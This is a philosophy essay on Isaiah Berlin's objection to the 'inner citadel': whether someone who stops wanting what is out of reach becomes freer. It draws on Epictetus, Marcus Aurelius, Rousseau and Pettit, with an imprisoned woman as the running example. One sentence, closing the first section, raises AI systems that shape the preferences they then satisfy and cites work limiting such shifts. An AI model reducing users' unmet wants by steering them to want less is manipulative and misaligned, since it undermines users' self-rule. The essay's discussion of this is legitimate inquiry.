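# Can a person become freer by giving up desires that cannot be satisfied? Berlin's objection to the inner citadel

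## What is at issue when someone gives up a blocked desire?

Most people would say that freedom is something like being able to do what you want. If so, a person can become freer either by becoming able to do more or by wanting less. Stoics, Buddhist sages and ascetics of various religions have recommended wanting less since antiquity, and some of them called the result freedom. In a 1958 lecture at Oxford, the British philosopher and historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin argued that someone who stops wanting what is out of reach may find peace but does not become freer by it. Philosophers still disagree about this, largely because they disagree about what freedom is. The dispute has also spread to related questions, such as how to measure freedom and whether people are well off when they get what they want.

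Suppose a woman is serving a ten-year prison sentence. In her first year she wants to leave, so she tries the door, files appeals and counts the days. By her sixth year she has a routine, a job in the prison library and a friend in the next cell, and she sincerely wants to stay. In both years the door is locked, and the warden would stop her if she tried to walk out.

An *option* is something a person could do or be in a given choice, whether or not they want it. The prisoner's options are leaving and staying, and the warden has closed the first. In year one she prefers to leave and in year six she prefers to stay, so only her preference has changed. If it changed because leaving was impossible, this is *adaptation*, a change in what a person wants because the thing wanted is unavailable. If she had instead come to prefer staying because she fell in love with the librarian, and would have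 wanted to stay even with the door unlocked, the change would not be adaptation.

### Two ways to close the gap

In year one the prisoner wants something she does not have. She can remove the obstacle, by winning an appeal or digging a tunnel, or she can remove the desire. Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, compares this to the choice of a man with a wounded leg, who can end the pain by healing the wound or by cutting off the leg and training himself to want nothing that requires it.

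That comparison is a bit loaded, since everyone counts an amputation as a loss. The philosopher Richard Holton is more neutral in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* (1983), a study of irrationality by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster. Holton writes that if all that matters is satisfying one's desires, then changing the desire to fit the world should be just as good as changing the world to fit the desire. Perhaps sometimes it is, but the two remedies leave the prisoner in different positions. Suppose that in year seven her mother falls ill and she wants to go home after all. She can go if she won her appeal, but if she only stopped wanting to leave, her desire is blocked again.

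Elster's title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. Holton points out that this fox has made a mistake, because the grapes are not sour. A fox who simply stopped wanting them would have made no mistake. Similarly, the prisoner might persuade herself that her home town has gone to ruin, which is false, or she might just lose interest in it. Her loss of interest is harder to criticise, since nobody can correct it by telling her the facts.

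### Four claims about the prisoner

Someone might say that by year six the prisoner is less frustrated, feels freer, is better off, and is freer. These are four separate claims, though they are easy to confuse, and a person could accept the first three and reject the last.

If frustration means wanting an option that is closed, then she is less frustrated almost by definition, but only with respect to the desire she gave up. She may have stopped wanting to leave and still badly want to see her daughter more than once a month.

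Whether she feels freer is a question about her psychology, and she is the best judge of it. She may stop being frustrated without feeling freer, since some people who stop hoping feel numb instead. Even if she does feel freer, that does not show that she is free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) makes the general point that it is logically possible for a free person to be unhappy or an unfree person to be happy.

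Whether she is better off depends on what makes a life go well. If it is getting what one wants, she has gained. Elster would disagree. On Holton's account, he thinks the fox would have done better with the grapes, however well it copes without them. But even if she is better off, that does not make her freer, any more than becoming richer would. Berlin says that a person may rightly give up some liberty for the sake of justice or a quiet conscience, but that it is a confusion to call what they gain liberty. Conversely, a governor who pardons the prisoner in year six, but releases her with no money and nobody to call, has made her freer and quite possibly worse off.

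So the real dispute is over the claim that she is freer, and more information about her mood will not settle it.

### What it would take for her to be free

Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from Isaiah Berlin's "Two Concepts of Liberty", his inaugural lecture as Chichele Professor of Social and Political Theory at Oxford, a post he took up in 1957. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, admirers and critics agree that the lecture's central distinction remains a basic starting point for discussions of political freedom. The lecture also gave the old argument about wanting less its modern form. Berlin compared the sage who masters his own desires with a ruler who reshapes other people's, and asked whether a definition of freedom that says the sage makes himself freer would also imply that the ruler makes his subjects freer.

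His distinction rests on two questions. One is how large an area other people leave a person to act in. *Negative freedom* is the absence of obstacles that other people put in a person's way. Someone who cannot jump ten feet in the air, or cannot read because of blindness, lacks an ability, and Berlin thinks it would be eccentric to call that person enslaved or coerced. Similarly, if a landslide had sealed the prisoner's cell, nobody would have taken away her liberty. But the warden has taken it away, and since he and his lock are still there in year six, she seems to lack the negative freedom to leave just as she did in year one.

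That is a little quick, though, because it is not yet clear which obstacles count. Perhaps an obstacle makes a person unfree only if it stands between them and something they want. This leads to *freedom as nonfrustration*, the view that a choice is free if the option the person prefers is open. On this view the prisoner's choice is unfree in year one and free in year six, though the door has been locked throughout. Or perhaps the obstacle counts whatever the person wants. On *freedom as noninterference*, a choice is free only if others would block none of its options, wanted or unwanted. Then the prisoner's choice is unfree in both years, and her change of heart makes no difference. (A more demanding view, freedom as nondomination, adds that nobody may have unchecked power to close the options.)

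Berlin finds the nonfrustration view in John Stuart Mill, who on his reading defined liberty as the ability to do what one wishes. He rejects it because people could then free themselves by wishing for less. Defenders of negative freedom have mostly followed him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they tend to say that nobody prevents a free person from doing whatever they *might* desire, rather than that a free person can do what they desire. On this definition, the prisoner in year six is still unfree even though she does not desire to leave, because she might, and the warden would stop her.

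The intuition behind noninterference is much older than Berlin. John Locke gave an example in 1690, retold in Broadview Press' *Cans and Can'ts* (2011). Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks the door. The man wakes up with a person he has been wanting to talk to and is glad to stay. He stays voluntarily, but he is not free, because he could not leave if he wanted to. In *An Essay, Book II, Chapter XXI*, Locke says that a person is free only where doing a thing and not doing it would equally follow from what their mind prefers. Locke's man differs from the prisoner in that he wanted to stay from the moment he woke, so no desire of his had to adapt. Locke's rule is also about a person's power to act, regardless of who or what takes it away, so a landslide blocking the door would make the man as unfree as the lock does.

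Berlin's other question is who, or what, is in control. *Positive freedom* is being one's own master, or being governed by a self or by reasons that are one's own. The encyclopedia's entry on liberty gives the example of a driver who is addicted to cigarettes and makes a detour to reach the tobacco shop before it closes, although she knows this will probably make her miss a train she cares about catching. She meets no traffic or roadblocks, but she does not seem to be in charge of where she is going.

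It is harder to say whether the prisoner has become freer in this sense, because positive freedom covers several related ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin, he gave it two basic definitions: the ability to pursue and achieve the goals one wills, and self-rule as opposed to dependence on others. By the first definition, the prisoner has gained some freedom by year six, since she now wills to stay and succeeds. By the second, it is hard to see much of a gain, because the warden still decides when she wakes and eats, and being content with his decisions does not make them her own.

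Some later defenders of positive freedom accept that a person can become freer by desiring less, which seems to commit them to saying that a perfectly contented slave is free. The philosopher John Christman, another defender, looks instead at how a person came by the desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a woman who wants to conform to her community's rules is positively free if she knew of other reasonable options when she formed that desire, those options were genuinely available to her, and she weighed them rationally. The prisoner seems to fail this test however carefully she thought, because leaving was never available.

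### How she came to want to stay

The story so far leaves out how the prisoner's desire changed, which is what Christman cares about. It could have changed in at least three ways.

She might have changed the desire herself. Her last appeal fails in year two, and she decides that eight more years of longing will ruin her, so she tries to get rid of the desire. She puts away the photographs, takes up Latin and practises focusing on the present. Elster calls this character planning. It involves a desire that one's own desires fit the world, and Holton, who has Stoic and Buddhist strategies in mind, says that it seems perfectly rational.

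Or it might have happened without her noticing. One year she wanted to leave and a few years later she did not, and if someone asked her why, she would talk about the library. This is closer to the case of the fox, whose desires adjust through what Elster describes as a drive working behind his back. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, thinks the trouble is that the person is necessarily unaware of the true explanation of her preference, so she has not decided on it for herself. He argues that the process being unconscious cannot be enough to make it a problem, because hunger and sleepiness also produce desires unconsciously and nobody thinks eating dinner threatens autonomy. Following Elster, Colburn reserves "adaptive preference formation" for this unnoticed kind, while adaptation in the broader sense includes the planned kind too.

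The warden might also have brought the change about. Contented prisoners are less trouble, so he holds back her letters, gives privileges to inmates who speak well of the place and shows films about crime and unemployment outside. Berlin describes someone like this, a tyrant or "hidden persuader" who conditions his subjects or customers to lose their original wishes and embrace the life he has invented for them. Berlin says they will feel free but have the very opposite of political freedom. In an actual prison these three histories would be hard to tell apart, because a warden may be able to bring about the change just by keeping her locked up.

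Many people will feel that the prisoner who trained herself has achieved something and that the one whose desires the warden changed has been wronged. Few of the views above can explain this difference. If freedom is nonfrustration, she is free in year six in all three versions, including the warden's, because her freedom depends only on what she now prefers and whether it is open to her. If freedom is noninterference, she is unfree in all three. Only some accounts of positive freedom consider how she came to have her preferences. Anyone who wants to justify the feeling that the cases differ will need one of those accounts or a value other than freedom.

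Whether Berlin was right depends on whether a free choice requires that even unwanted options be open, whether anyone can define or measure freedom without mentioning desires, and whether it matters who changed the desire. Two further questions are whether his objection also applies to welfare, and whether people in fact fare better once they give up on something they cannot have. The same problem now arises for AI systems, which can shape the preferences they go on to satisfy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) denies that satisfying an induced preference amounts to flourishing, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift what a person prefers. It is still unsettled whether a system serves its users when it reduces their unmet wants by leading them to want less.

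## Why have some thinkers held that wanting less makes a person freer?

The fullest surviving ancient case for freedom through wanting less comes from Epictetus, a former slave from Hierapolis in Asia Minor. In the first century CE he belonged for a time to Epaphroditus, an important administrator at Nero's court. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus*, he eventually gained his freedom and taught in Rome. He had to leave, presumably because the emperor Domitian banned philosophers from Italy, and then ran a school at Nicopolis in north-west Greece. His teaching survives in the *Discourses*, which the historian Arrian wrote up, and in a short abridgment, the *Handbook*.

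Epictetus belonged to the Stoic school, which Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC. Zeno already held that only the wise are free and that everyone else is a slave. In Literary Hub's *What the Stoic Philosophers Knew About Being Free*, an extract from a 2018 book, the classicist A. A. Long grants that this can sound callous towards people who were actually enslaved. But he adds that it was also radical in an economy built on slavery, because it denied that legal status determined whether a person was free.

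### Epictetus's argument

*Discourses* 4.1, the longest chapter on the subject, is available in a Victorian translation on Perseids, an online collection of classical texts. It opens by defining a free person as one who lives as he wishes: nobody can compel or hinder him, he gets what he desires, and he never falls into what he is trying to avoid.

Epictetus's view is close to the everyday idea that freedom is being able to do what you want, but it is much stricter. Most people would call someone free who usually gets their way. Epictetus thinks you are not free if someone else *could* get in your way, even if they are leaving you alone. He compares a person in that position to a slave during the Saturnalia, the Roman festival when slaves had a few days of licence, because the master is only temporarily away.

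In the *Discourses*, Epictetus defines a master as anyone who has the power to give you something you desire or take it away. He repeats the definition almost word for word in *The Handbook*. He says that people fear Caesar only because Caesar controls death, exile, prison, disgrace and the loss of their property. The number of masters you have therefore depends on how many things you want or dread.

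Epictetus then takes an imaginary student through a list. Is it in your power to have a healthy body, or a handsome one? To keep your estate, your clothes, your horses? To make sure that your children and friends stay alive? The student says no each time. Then Epictetus asks whether anyone can make you assent to something that seems false to you, and here the student agrees that nobody can. (An interrogator can make me say that two and two are five, but he can't get me to believe it by hurting me.)

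The student is slower to agree about desire. He reasonably objects that a man who threatens him with death or chains can make him go after something he would not have chosen. Epictetus asks whether such a man would have any hold over someone who despised death and chains. He would not, so the threat works only through fear, and that fear is the threatened person's own. The student then asks what happens if he sets out to walk and somebody stops him. Epictetus replies that the person has stopped his body, as he might stop a stone. Walking needs a body, so it was never among the things that are up to the student.

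Epictetus's *Handbook* opens by distinguishing what is up to us, such as our opinions, impulses, desires and aversions, from what is not, such as our bodies, property, reputations and offices. Other people or circumstances can thwart your desire for anything in the second group, but they cannot thwart you if you desire only to judge and choose well. Near the end of *Discourses* 4.1, Epictetus therefore says that freedom comes "by removing the desire" rather than by getting everything you wanted. Elsewhere in the *Discourses*, when a tyrant threatens to put him in chains, he answers that the tyrant can fetter his leg but that not even Zeus can overpower his will.

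The reasoning seems valid. If being free means being impossible to thwart, and only a person's own judgements and choices are safe from other people, then only someone who cares about nothing else is free. Berlin rejects the first premise because he does not think freedom depends on what a person happens to desire.

The other premise is weaker than Epictetus allows. He imagines someone trying to change your desires with threats, which brave people can defy. But the warden who holds back a prisoner's letters and shows her films about crime outside isn't threatening her, and he may change what she wants without her noticing anything to defy. Epictetus could reply that she still assented to the warden's picture of the world when she could have refused to, but this asks a lot of someone with no other source of news.

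He thought control over one's desires was hard to achieve. He told students to practise from morning to evening, starting with a clay pot or cup and working up through a tunic, a dog, a horse and a bit of land to their own bodies, and then their children, wives and brothers. When someone asks whether he is free, he says he wishes and prays to be, but still values his poor body too much. His examples of free people are Socrates and Diogenes, both long dead.

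### Why a slave can be freer than a consul

Epictetus says that a man who has twice been consul, Rome's highest elected magistrate, will probably hit you if you tell him he is as much a slave as someone who has been sold three times. The man protests that his father was free, that he himself is a senator and a friend of Caesar, and that he owns many slaves. He asks who could compel him except Caesar, the lord of everyone. Epictetus answers that the man has just admitted to having a master, and that being a slave in a large household is no consolation.

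The consul has other masters too. He kissed the hands of influential people's slaves to win his office. Perhaps he once fell in love and pleaded outside a door at night. As Caesar's friend he sleeps badly, feels hurt if Caesar does not invite him to dinner, and if Caesar does, spends the meal afraid of saying something that will get him beheaded.

Epictetus also describes a slave who longs for his freedom and thinks that everything will be fine once he has it. His master frees him, and now he has nowhere to eat, so he flatters someone for a supper. He falls in love and is so miserable that he misses the days when another man fed and clothed him. Then he decides he needs the gold ring of a higher rank, and after that a military career. If he succeeds, he ends up in the senate, which Epictetus calls the finest and most splendid slavery of all.

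Pirates captured Diogenes, the Cynic philosopher of the fourth century BC, and put him up for sale. He told them off for feeding their captives badly, and once a buyer had taken him home, he criticised the man's clothes and haircut and explained how to bring up his children. Epictetus says that Diogenes was free because he had thrown away all the handles by which anyone could take hold of him. If you seized his property, he let you have it, and if you seized his leg, he would have let go of the leg. So Berlin's comparison with a man who amputates his wounded leg exaggerates this view less than it seems to.

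Epictetus judges how free a person is by how many ways others have to control him. He would not deny that a consul, who can travel, command troops and spend a fortune, has far more options than a slave, who can do hardly any of this. But the consul's office, fortune and place at Caesar's table give others many ways to control him.

The same idea explains why Epictetus doesn't think contentment is enough to make a person free. He says that a tame lion that people keep and feed is more slavish the more comfortably it lives. The prisoner, in her sixth year, has a routine, a library job and a friend, all of which the warden could take away. She has given up the one large desire he was blocking, but she now has several others that he could block at any time. Epictetus would say that she still has a master, who is only away from home. To be free by his standard, she would have to be able to lose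 the library job as calmly as she has given up on leaving.

So the Stoic view is more demanding than freedom as nonfrustration. Like freedom as nondomination, it is concerned with whether anyone has the power to interfere, not just whether they are using it. But a defender of nondomination wants to take away the master's power, whereas Epictetus wants the slave to stop caring about the things the master has power over.

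Epictetus's animal examples only partly support his argument. Right after the lions, he praises caged birds that starve themselves or escape at the first opening because they long to fly where they choose and live in the open air. These are externals, and a bird that followed the *Handbook* would have stopped caring about them. Epictetus seems to be using the appeal of the ordinary notion of freedom to recommend quite a different one.

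Long argues that Berlin's two concepts of liberty entail each other in Epictetus. He paraphrases the *Handbook* as advising anyone who wants to be free from coercion to restrict their wishes and aversions to what they completely control. This works if people are coerced only if something they want is blocked. But if obstacles to what a person *might* want also count, Diogenes was much less free than the pirates who held him captive.

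### What the Stoics did not say

Stoics led active lives, and their theory explains why they had reason to act rather than stay at home and wait for whatever came.

The Stoics held that a thing is good only if it benefits its owner in every circumstance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Stoicism gives the example of someone who would spend any money he had on heroin. Money would not benefit him, so money is not good, and the same goes for health and reputation. Only virtue always benefits its owner, and it is enough for happiness. Everything else is "indifferent", meaning that a good life does not require it. But some indifferent things, such as health and wealth, suit human nature, and it is reasonable to pursue these *preferred indifferents* when nothing more important is at stake. The Stoics used separate verbs for the two attitudes, saying that a person *chooses* a virtuous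 action but only *selects* health. Happiness lies in selecting well, whether or not one gets the thing selected.

It sounds odd to say that it matters whether I pursue health sensibly if being healthy makes no difference to my happiness. Epictetus replies with the example of a ball game in another chapter of the *Discourses* on Perseids. The players don't think the ball is worth anything, but they run after it and try hard to catch it because that is what playing well is.

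or fail to find... the ball in my hands at the end, and either way I may have played well. The analogy goes some way, although people can walk away from a ball game more easily than from their health.

A Stoic also pursues such things *with reservation*, wanting them only on the condition that nothing prevents it. Seneca, the Roman statesman and Stoic, writes in *On Peace of Mind* (Standard Ebooks) that he will set sail "unless anything happens to prevent me". Epictetus also uses the example of a sea voyage. He says you can choose the captain, the crew, the day and the right moment, and should do so carefully. If a storm then comes up, you have done your part, and the ship is the captain's business. If it starts to sink, the only thing left to you is to drown without screaming or blaming God.

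Suppose two passengers on this ship are bound for Italy, and the storm drives them back to Greece. The first simply wanted to reach Italy, so he has failed. The second wanted to reach Italy if nothing prevented it, and to conduct himself well on the way. The storm prevented him from reaching Italy, so his first wish has not failed, and he can still fulfil the second. Both men took equal care over the captain and the weather, and both are back in Greece. The second man's reservation, "if nothing prevents it", kept his wish from failing but did not bring him any closer to Italy.

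The Stoics would say that adding "if nothing prevents it" to a wish does nothing unless you mean it, and that the test is how you behave when something does prevent it. This would be their reply to someone who might suspect a trick, since anybody could add those words to any wish to make it safe.

Whether a storm stopped the ship or an official closed the harbour out of spite makes no difference to either passenger's wish. Epictetus accepts this. In the *Handbook*, someone complains that the man who took his estate is a bad man, and Epictetus asks why it matters to him whom the giver used to demand it back. On Berlin's account of negative freedom, it matters a great deal whether a person or a natural event caused the obstacle.

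The Stoics' reputation for passivity comes partly from the *Handbook*, which tells beginners to destroy desire completely for the present. They may still use their impulses to act, lightly and with reservation, but the advice can sound like an instruction to do nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the *Handbook*, which is an abridgment, sometimes gives a misleading impression of Epictetus's motives.

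Seneca thinks the philosopher Athenodorus, who recommended retiring from public life in bad times, gave in too soon. He says someone who can't serve in the army should stand for office, someone who has to live as a private citizen should plead for others in court, and someone who is silenced should help his fellow citizens silently. He also advises people to keep their desires close to home and leave alone what is impossible or very difficult, but he says this advice is for imperfect people and the wise man doesn't need to be so timid.

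A Stoic prisoner, then, would keep filing appeals. She would select release as the reasonable aim and write the best brief she could, but she would not let her happiness depend on the judge. The Stoics can also answer the charge of sour grapes, because they deny that things like release or high office are good, even for people who can have them. A consul, for example, is supposed to stop craving his office while he still holds it.

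This is harder to say once her last appeal has failed. Epictetus quotes Chrysippus, the third head of the school, who said that he would keep selecting health as long as the future was uncertain, but would move towards illness if he knew he was fated to be ill. Likewise, a foot with a mind would be willing to step in the mud for the sake of the whole body. That looks much like adaptation. Chrysippus thought it reasonable because he believed that a rational and benevolent god arranges what happens. Someone who does not believe this can still follow the advice for peace of mind, but they no longer have his reason for thinking that their illness serves a greater whole.

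### Marcus Aurelius's citadel

Berlin's phrase "inner citadel" goes back to Marcus Aurelius, Roman emperor from 161 to 180. In his private notes, the *Meditations* (8.48), he reminds himself that the governing part of the mind is invincible when it withdraws into itself and refuses to do what it does not choose. He calls a mind free from passions a citadel and says people have no stronger place to take refuge.

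Epictetus, whom Marcus had read, also described a fortress inside us, but in the Perseids text of 4.1 tyrants occupy it. These tyrants are our attachments to the body, property, reputation and family, and we have to expel them by changing our opinions. The two images are compatible if Marcus's fortress is the mind after it has expelled the tyrants.

Marcus remained active in public life, however, and spent much of his reign on campaign. Elsewhere in the *Meditations* he tells himself to retreat into his own mind often and briefly, so that he can go back to his work without resentment. The philosopher William Irwin makes the general point in his Cato Unbound essay *Inner Freedom*, where he writes that the Stoic is no doormat and will try to change things, while recognising that the outcome is beyond her control.

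### Rousseau's balance

Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Emile* (1762) describes how a tutor might raise a boy from birth to marriage. In its second book, Rousseau says that the truly free man wants only what he can do and does what he pleases. His argument resembles Epictetus's. Someone who needs other people's help to do what he wants depends on them, and even a ruler is servile if his power rests on his subjects' opinions, because he has to keep managing them.

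Rousseau, however, recommends reducing our desires only until they equal our powers. If our desires fell below our powers, he says, some of our faculties would lie idle and we would not enjoy our whole being. Increasing our powers does not help if our desires grow faster. Strength here is relative to need, so an insect with more strength than it needs is strong, and an elephant whose needs exceed its strength is weak.

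Rousseau also cares about where an obstacle comes from, which Epictetus did not. He thinks dependence on things is natural and does not harm freedom, but dependence on other people corrupts both sides. So he would have a reason to deny that the prisoner in her sixth year is free. She wants only what she can do, but she can do it only as long as the warden allows. A similar objection applies to Rousseau's own scheme, in which the tutor secretly arranges Emile's surroundings so that the boy meets obstacles that look natural and learns to want what the tutor intended.

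### Buddhist sages and Schopenhauer

Berlin mentions Buddhist sages and the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer alongside the Stoics, but neither the sages nor Schopenhauer was mainly trying to show how a person can act as they wish.

Irwin summarises the Buddha's Four Noble Truths as the claims that life is suffering, or at least unsatisfactory; that the cause is desire, which clings to impermanent things as if they were permanent; that liberation from suffering is possible; and that an eightfold path, which includes meditation, leads to it. Buddhists generally deny that there is a lasting self, so the image of a self retreating into a citadel fits their view badly.

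Schopenhauer argued in *The World as Will and Representation* (1818) that all willing comes from lack, and that a satisfied desire soon gives way to another one or to boredom. He thought the way out was for the will to deny itself, as the great ascetics had done. He called this freedom, but the ascetic is no better at getting what he wants, because he has stopped willing. Berlin credits Schopenhauer with seeing that only death could make such a liberation total. Schopenhauer did not recommend suicide, however, because he thought that a person who kills himself still wants life and is only dissatisfied with the conditions of his own.

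## How does Berlin's argument against the inner citadel work?

Berlin made his case against the Stoics in "The Retreat to the Inner Citadel", the third section of his lecture. The section is only a few pages long, and he argues mostly through images. His editor, Henry Hardy, who has put several surviving drafts on the Berlin website at Wolfson College, Oxford, writes that Berlin tended in his later work to communicate by a repetitive "rhetorical scatter-gun" rather than "step by explicit logical step". Dictating the first draft probably added to this tendency. The images make different points, though they are easy to mistake for half a dozen versions of the same one, and some work better than others.

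### From the shortened frontier to the grave

Berlin's section on the inner citadel starts with someone who wants happiness, power or knowledge, but nature, accidents, other people or institutions stand in his way. He decides to strive for nothing he cannot be sure of getting, and compares himself to a ruler who pulls in his long, insecure frontiers so that he has less to defend. When a tyrant threatens him with prison, or with the loss of his property and the people he loves, the threats fail because he has killed his "natural affections" and no longer cares.

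Berlin grants that the retreat works. The tyrant can't bend this man to his will, and the ruler's country is harder to invade. But that country is also smaller, and Berlin says the retreat is a search for security that people have also called a search for freedom. He sees something of the same attitude in economic autarky. If a country gives up foreign oil because its suppliers might cut it off, they can no longer blackmail it, but it also has less oil.

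Berlin uses the example of a wounded leg to show what a person gives up for this security. Healing the leg and cutting it off would both end the pain, so if only pain mattered, it would make little difference which the patient chose. But he also wanted to walk, and amputation is a remedy only if he trains himself not to want that. Berlin has him consider amputation when the cure is "too difficult or uncertain", which is a much weaker condition than its being impossible. Someone who wants only what he is sure of getting will therefore give up many things he might have got.

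A Stoic could object that he would still try for those things with reservation, as Seneca did with his sea voyage. He could add that the tyrant cut off his leg and that his own part was only the training. That seems fair, but the training has not restored his leg.

Berlin then turns to Immanuel Kant, who identified freedom with controlling one's desires rather than getting rid of them, to explain what is wrong with manipulating people. If people create their own values, then a reformer who moulds them to his own pattern treats them as material, even if he does it for their own good. Berlin counts "all thought control and conditioning" as a denial of what makes them human. He objects here that conditioning degrades people, and doesn't mention how many options it leaves them.

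Berlin also thinks that people retreat into themselves when the world outside has become exceptionally harsh or unjust, as in Greece after Macedon ended the independence of the democracies, in Rome after the Republic, and in the German states after the Thirty Years War. This history makes the doctrine look like a reaction to defeat. It may well have been one for many people, but that doesn't explain Marcus Aurelius well, since he was the emperor. Nor does the history show that the doctrine is false, because a belief people adopt in bad times can still be true.

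Berlin then calls the doctrine that eliminating a desire is as good as satisfying it a "sublime" but "unmistakable" form of sour grapes. This is a new charge against the sage, because a ruler who has shortened his frontiers can admit that he misses the lost provinces, whereas the sage says that nothing he lost was worth having.

So far the argument has concerned people who change their own wishes, but the tyrant and the "hidden persuader" change other people's. Berlin's phrase recalls *The Hidden Persuaders*, the American journalist Vance Packard's exposé of advertisers' psychological techniques, published in 1957, the year before the lecture. Berlin uses the two figures to attack the definition of liberty he finds in Mill, the ability to do what one wishes. If that definition were right, a ruler could liberate his subjects by getting them to wish for the life he had already planned for them.

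Next Berlin imagines saving himself from an enemy by going indoors and locking every entrance and exit. He says he may be freer than if the enemy had captured him, but asks whether he is freer than if he had captured the enemy. So whether a retreat looks like a gain depends on the comparison, and people who recommend retreat tend to pick one that favors it. A slave who has mastered his fear of the whip can probably do more, even in the ordinary sense, than one too frightened to try anything, but he still can't do as much as someone whom nobody is threatening to whip.

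The image is unfair in one way, because the man indoors has locked the doors himself. Giving up the desire to leave does not by itself change a prisoner's options, and she could still walk out if the warden opened her cell.

Berlin finally argues that if a person keeps destroying everything through which the world can wound him, the process logically ends in suicide, since nobody alive is ever wholly secure. This is a reductio of the view that freedom means having no desires that anyone could block, because on that view a corpse would be completely free even though it can't do anything.

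This would not have shocked Epictetus. He told his students that they could leave if the house got too smoky, and that they should remember the door is open. He meant suicide, though he also told them to wait for God's signal. Some Stoics would also have accepted that the citadel can fall. Chrysippus thought that a wise man could lose his virtue through drunkenness or melancholy, though Cleanthes, his predecessor as head of the school, disagreed.

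Berlin's reductio is strongest against someone who, like Epictetus, wants to be completely invulnerable. It is much weaker against Rousseau, who would have people stop giving up desires once their desires match their powers. A defender of freedom as nonfrustration can also reply that the dead are neither free nor unfree, because only someone who makes choices can be either.

Berlin ends by noting that people can also remove obstacles, for example by persuading someone to make room in a carriage or by conquering a country. He adds that such acts may be unjust and cruel, but the conqueror is still freer. Berlin uses "freer" as a description, not as praise, so he can admire the sage's serenity without calling it liberty.

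### The definition Berlin had to replace

Berlin had himself defined liberty as doing what one wishes, near the start of the same lecture. In the text he published in 1958, political liberty is the area within which a man can do what he wants, and other people make him unfree to the degree that they prevent him from doing so. Some pages later, Berlin attributes this definition to Mill and says that it will not do.

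In an unsigned review for the *Times Literary Supplement* in 1959, the philosopher Richard Wollheim, a friend of Berlin's, pointed out that the lecture was inconsistent. If liberty is the absence of obstacles to a person's desires, a man who retreats to the inner citadel by giving up the desires he cannot satisfy has plenty of liberty, and Berlin could not deny this while keeping his own definition.

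The slip is easy to make because "doing what you want" is a natural way to describe freedom. Berlin continued to describe it this way after the review. In a 1962 television interview, published on the Berlin website, he says that freedom as self-government is "not so much a matter of allowing people to do what they want", which implies that liberal freedom is. But in the same answer he describes liberal freedom as giving everyone the fullest opportunity to live their own life, and the idea of opportunity is closer to his eventual view.

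Berlin corrected the definition in 1969, when he reprinted the lecture in *Four Essays on Liberty*. In the revised text, political liberty is the area in which a man "can act unobstructed by others", and others make him unfree when they prevent him from doing what he "could otherwise do". The revision wasn't very thorough, since later in the same paragraph Berlin still judges oppression by the part that other people play "in frustrating my wishes".

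His new introduction to the book is clearer. Berlin admits there that he had criticised the desire-based definition without realising that he had started from it. He allows that it is perhaps the most common sense of the word, but says that it was never his position. He now describes freedom in terms of open doors. How free a person is depends on which doors are open to him, and not on whether he wishes to go through them. An obstacle therefore counts if it blocks a choice he might make, as well as if it blocks the one he is making. (Berlin adds that it matters how many doors there are, how open they are and how important they are in the person's life, which makes trouble for anyone trying to add them up.)

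On this account, the prisoner would lose no freedom if she became restless again in year seven, because the door had been shut all along.

Berlin also concedes more to the Stoics in 1969 than he had in the lecture. He says that a person who rises above obstacles can reach peace and a noble detachment from other people's fears, and that this is freedom "in one sense". His example is the Stoic Posidonius, who was in agony from an illness and told the pain that it could do its worst and would never make him hate it. In Cicero, the source of the story, Posidonius instead refuses to admit that pain is an evil, which is closer to Stoic doctrine. Berlin also grants that a person who learns to want only what he can get may become happier or more secure. He denies only that this adds to civil or political freedom.

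Berlin compares spiritual freedom to a moral victory. A team that wins a moral victory may have something to be proud of, but it has still lost the match. Likewise, a person who gives up desires that cannot be satisfied may achieve something admirable without becoming freer in the ordinary sense.

After these concessions, Berlin and Epictetus disagree less than they first seem to. Both can say that Posidonius had gained something and that a man in chains lacks something. They disagree about which of the two should be called freedom. For Berlin, the basic sense is freedom from chains, prison and enslavement by others, and every other sense extends it or is a metaphor. Epictetus thought that being owned by another person mattered very little compared with being at the mercy of one's own desires. Berlin is probably right about the history of the word, since people presumably called a man a slave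 for having an owner before they called anyone a slave to his temper. That history alone doesn't show which kind of freedom is more worth having, but Berlin's 1969 argument doesn't depend on its doing so.

### The argument in steps

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit set the argument out more formally in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), with Thomas Hobbes in Mill's place as the person who holds the view under attack. Applied to the prisoner, it goes roughly like this:

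1. Suppose that a choice is free if the option the person prefers is open, and unfree if that option is closed.
2. In year one the prisoner prefers to leave, and the warden has closed that option, so her choice between leaving and staying is unfree.
3. In year six she prefers to stay, and that option is open, so her choice is now free, although the warden has changed nothing.
4. But nobody can free themselves from an obstacle merely by accommodating themselves to it.
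5. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

Steps 2 and 3 only apply step 1 to the case, and if all four are true then the conclusion follows. Anyone who wants to keep freedom as nonfrustration therefore has to reject step 4. (Pettit accepts step 4, and goes on to use a similar argument against Berlin's own view.)

Step 4 could mean that accommodating yourself to an obstacle does not remove it, which is obviously true, and Epictetus would agree. It could also mean that a person who has accommodated herself to an obstacle is still not free in the choice it affects. The argument needs this second meaning, which Epictetus would deny. Step 4 may appeal to readers partly because they mistake the second claim for the first.

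Epictetus would also dispute step 1. By his stricter standard, the prisoner is not free even in year six, because the warden could still thwart her at any time. But we can easily repair the argument by replacing her with a sage who cares only about judging well, which no warden can prevent. By Epictetus's standard, the sage is free in his cell, and he became free by changing what he cares about. Berlin would say that he is still locked up, and Epictetus would agree but still call him free.

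One way to tell whether this is an argument or just an intuition is to look for support for step 4 that doesn't rely on anyone's feelings about prisoners. A comparison with debt helps only if freedom is more like solvency than like contentment, which is what the two sides disagree about. A person can't pay off a debt by ceasing to worry about it, but can end a disappointment by ceasing to care.

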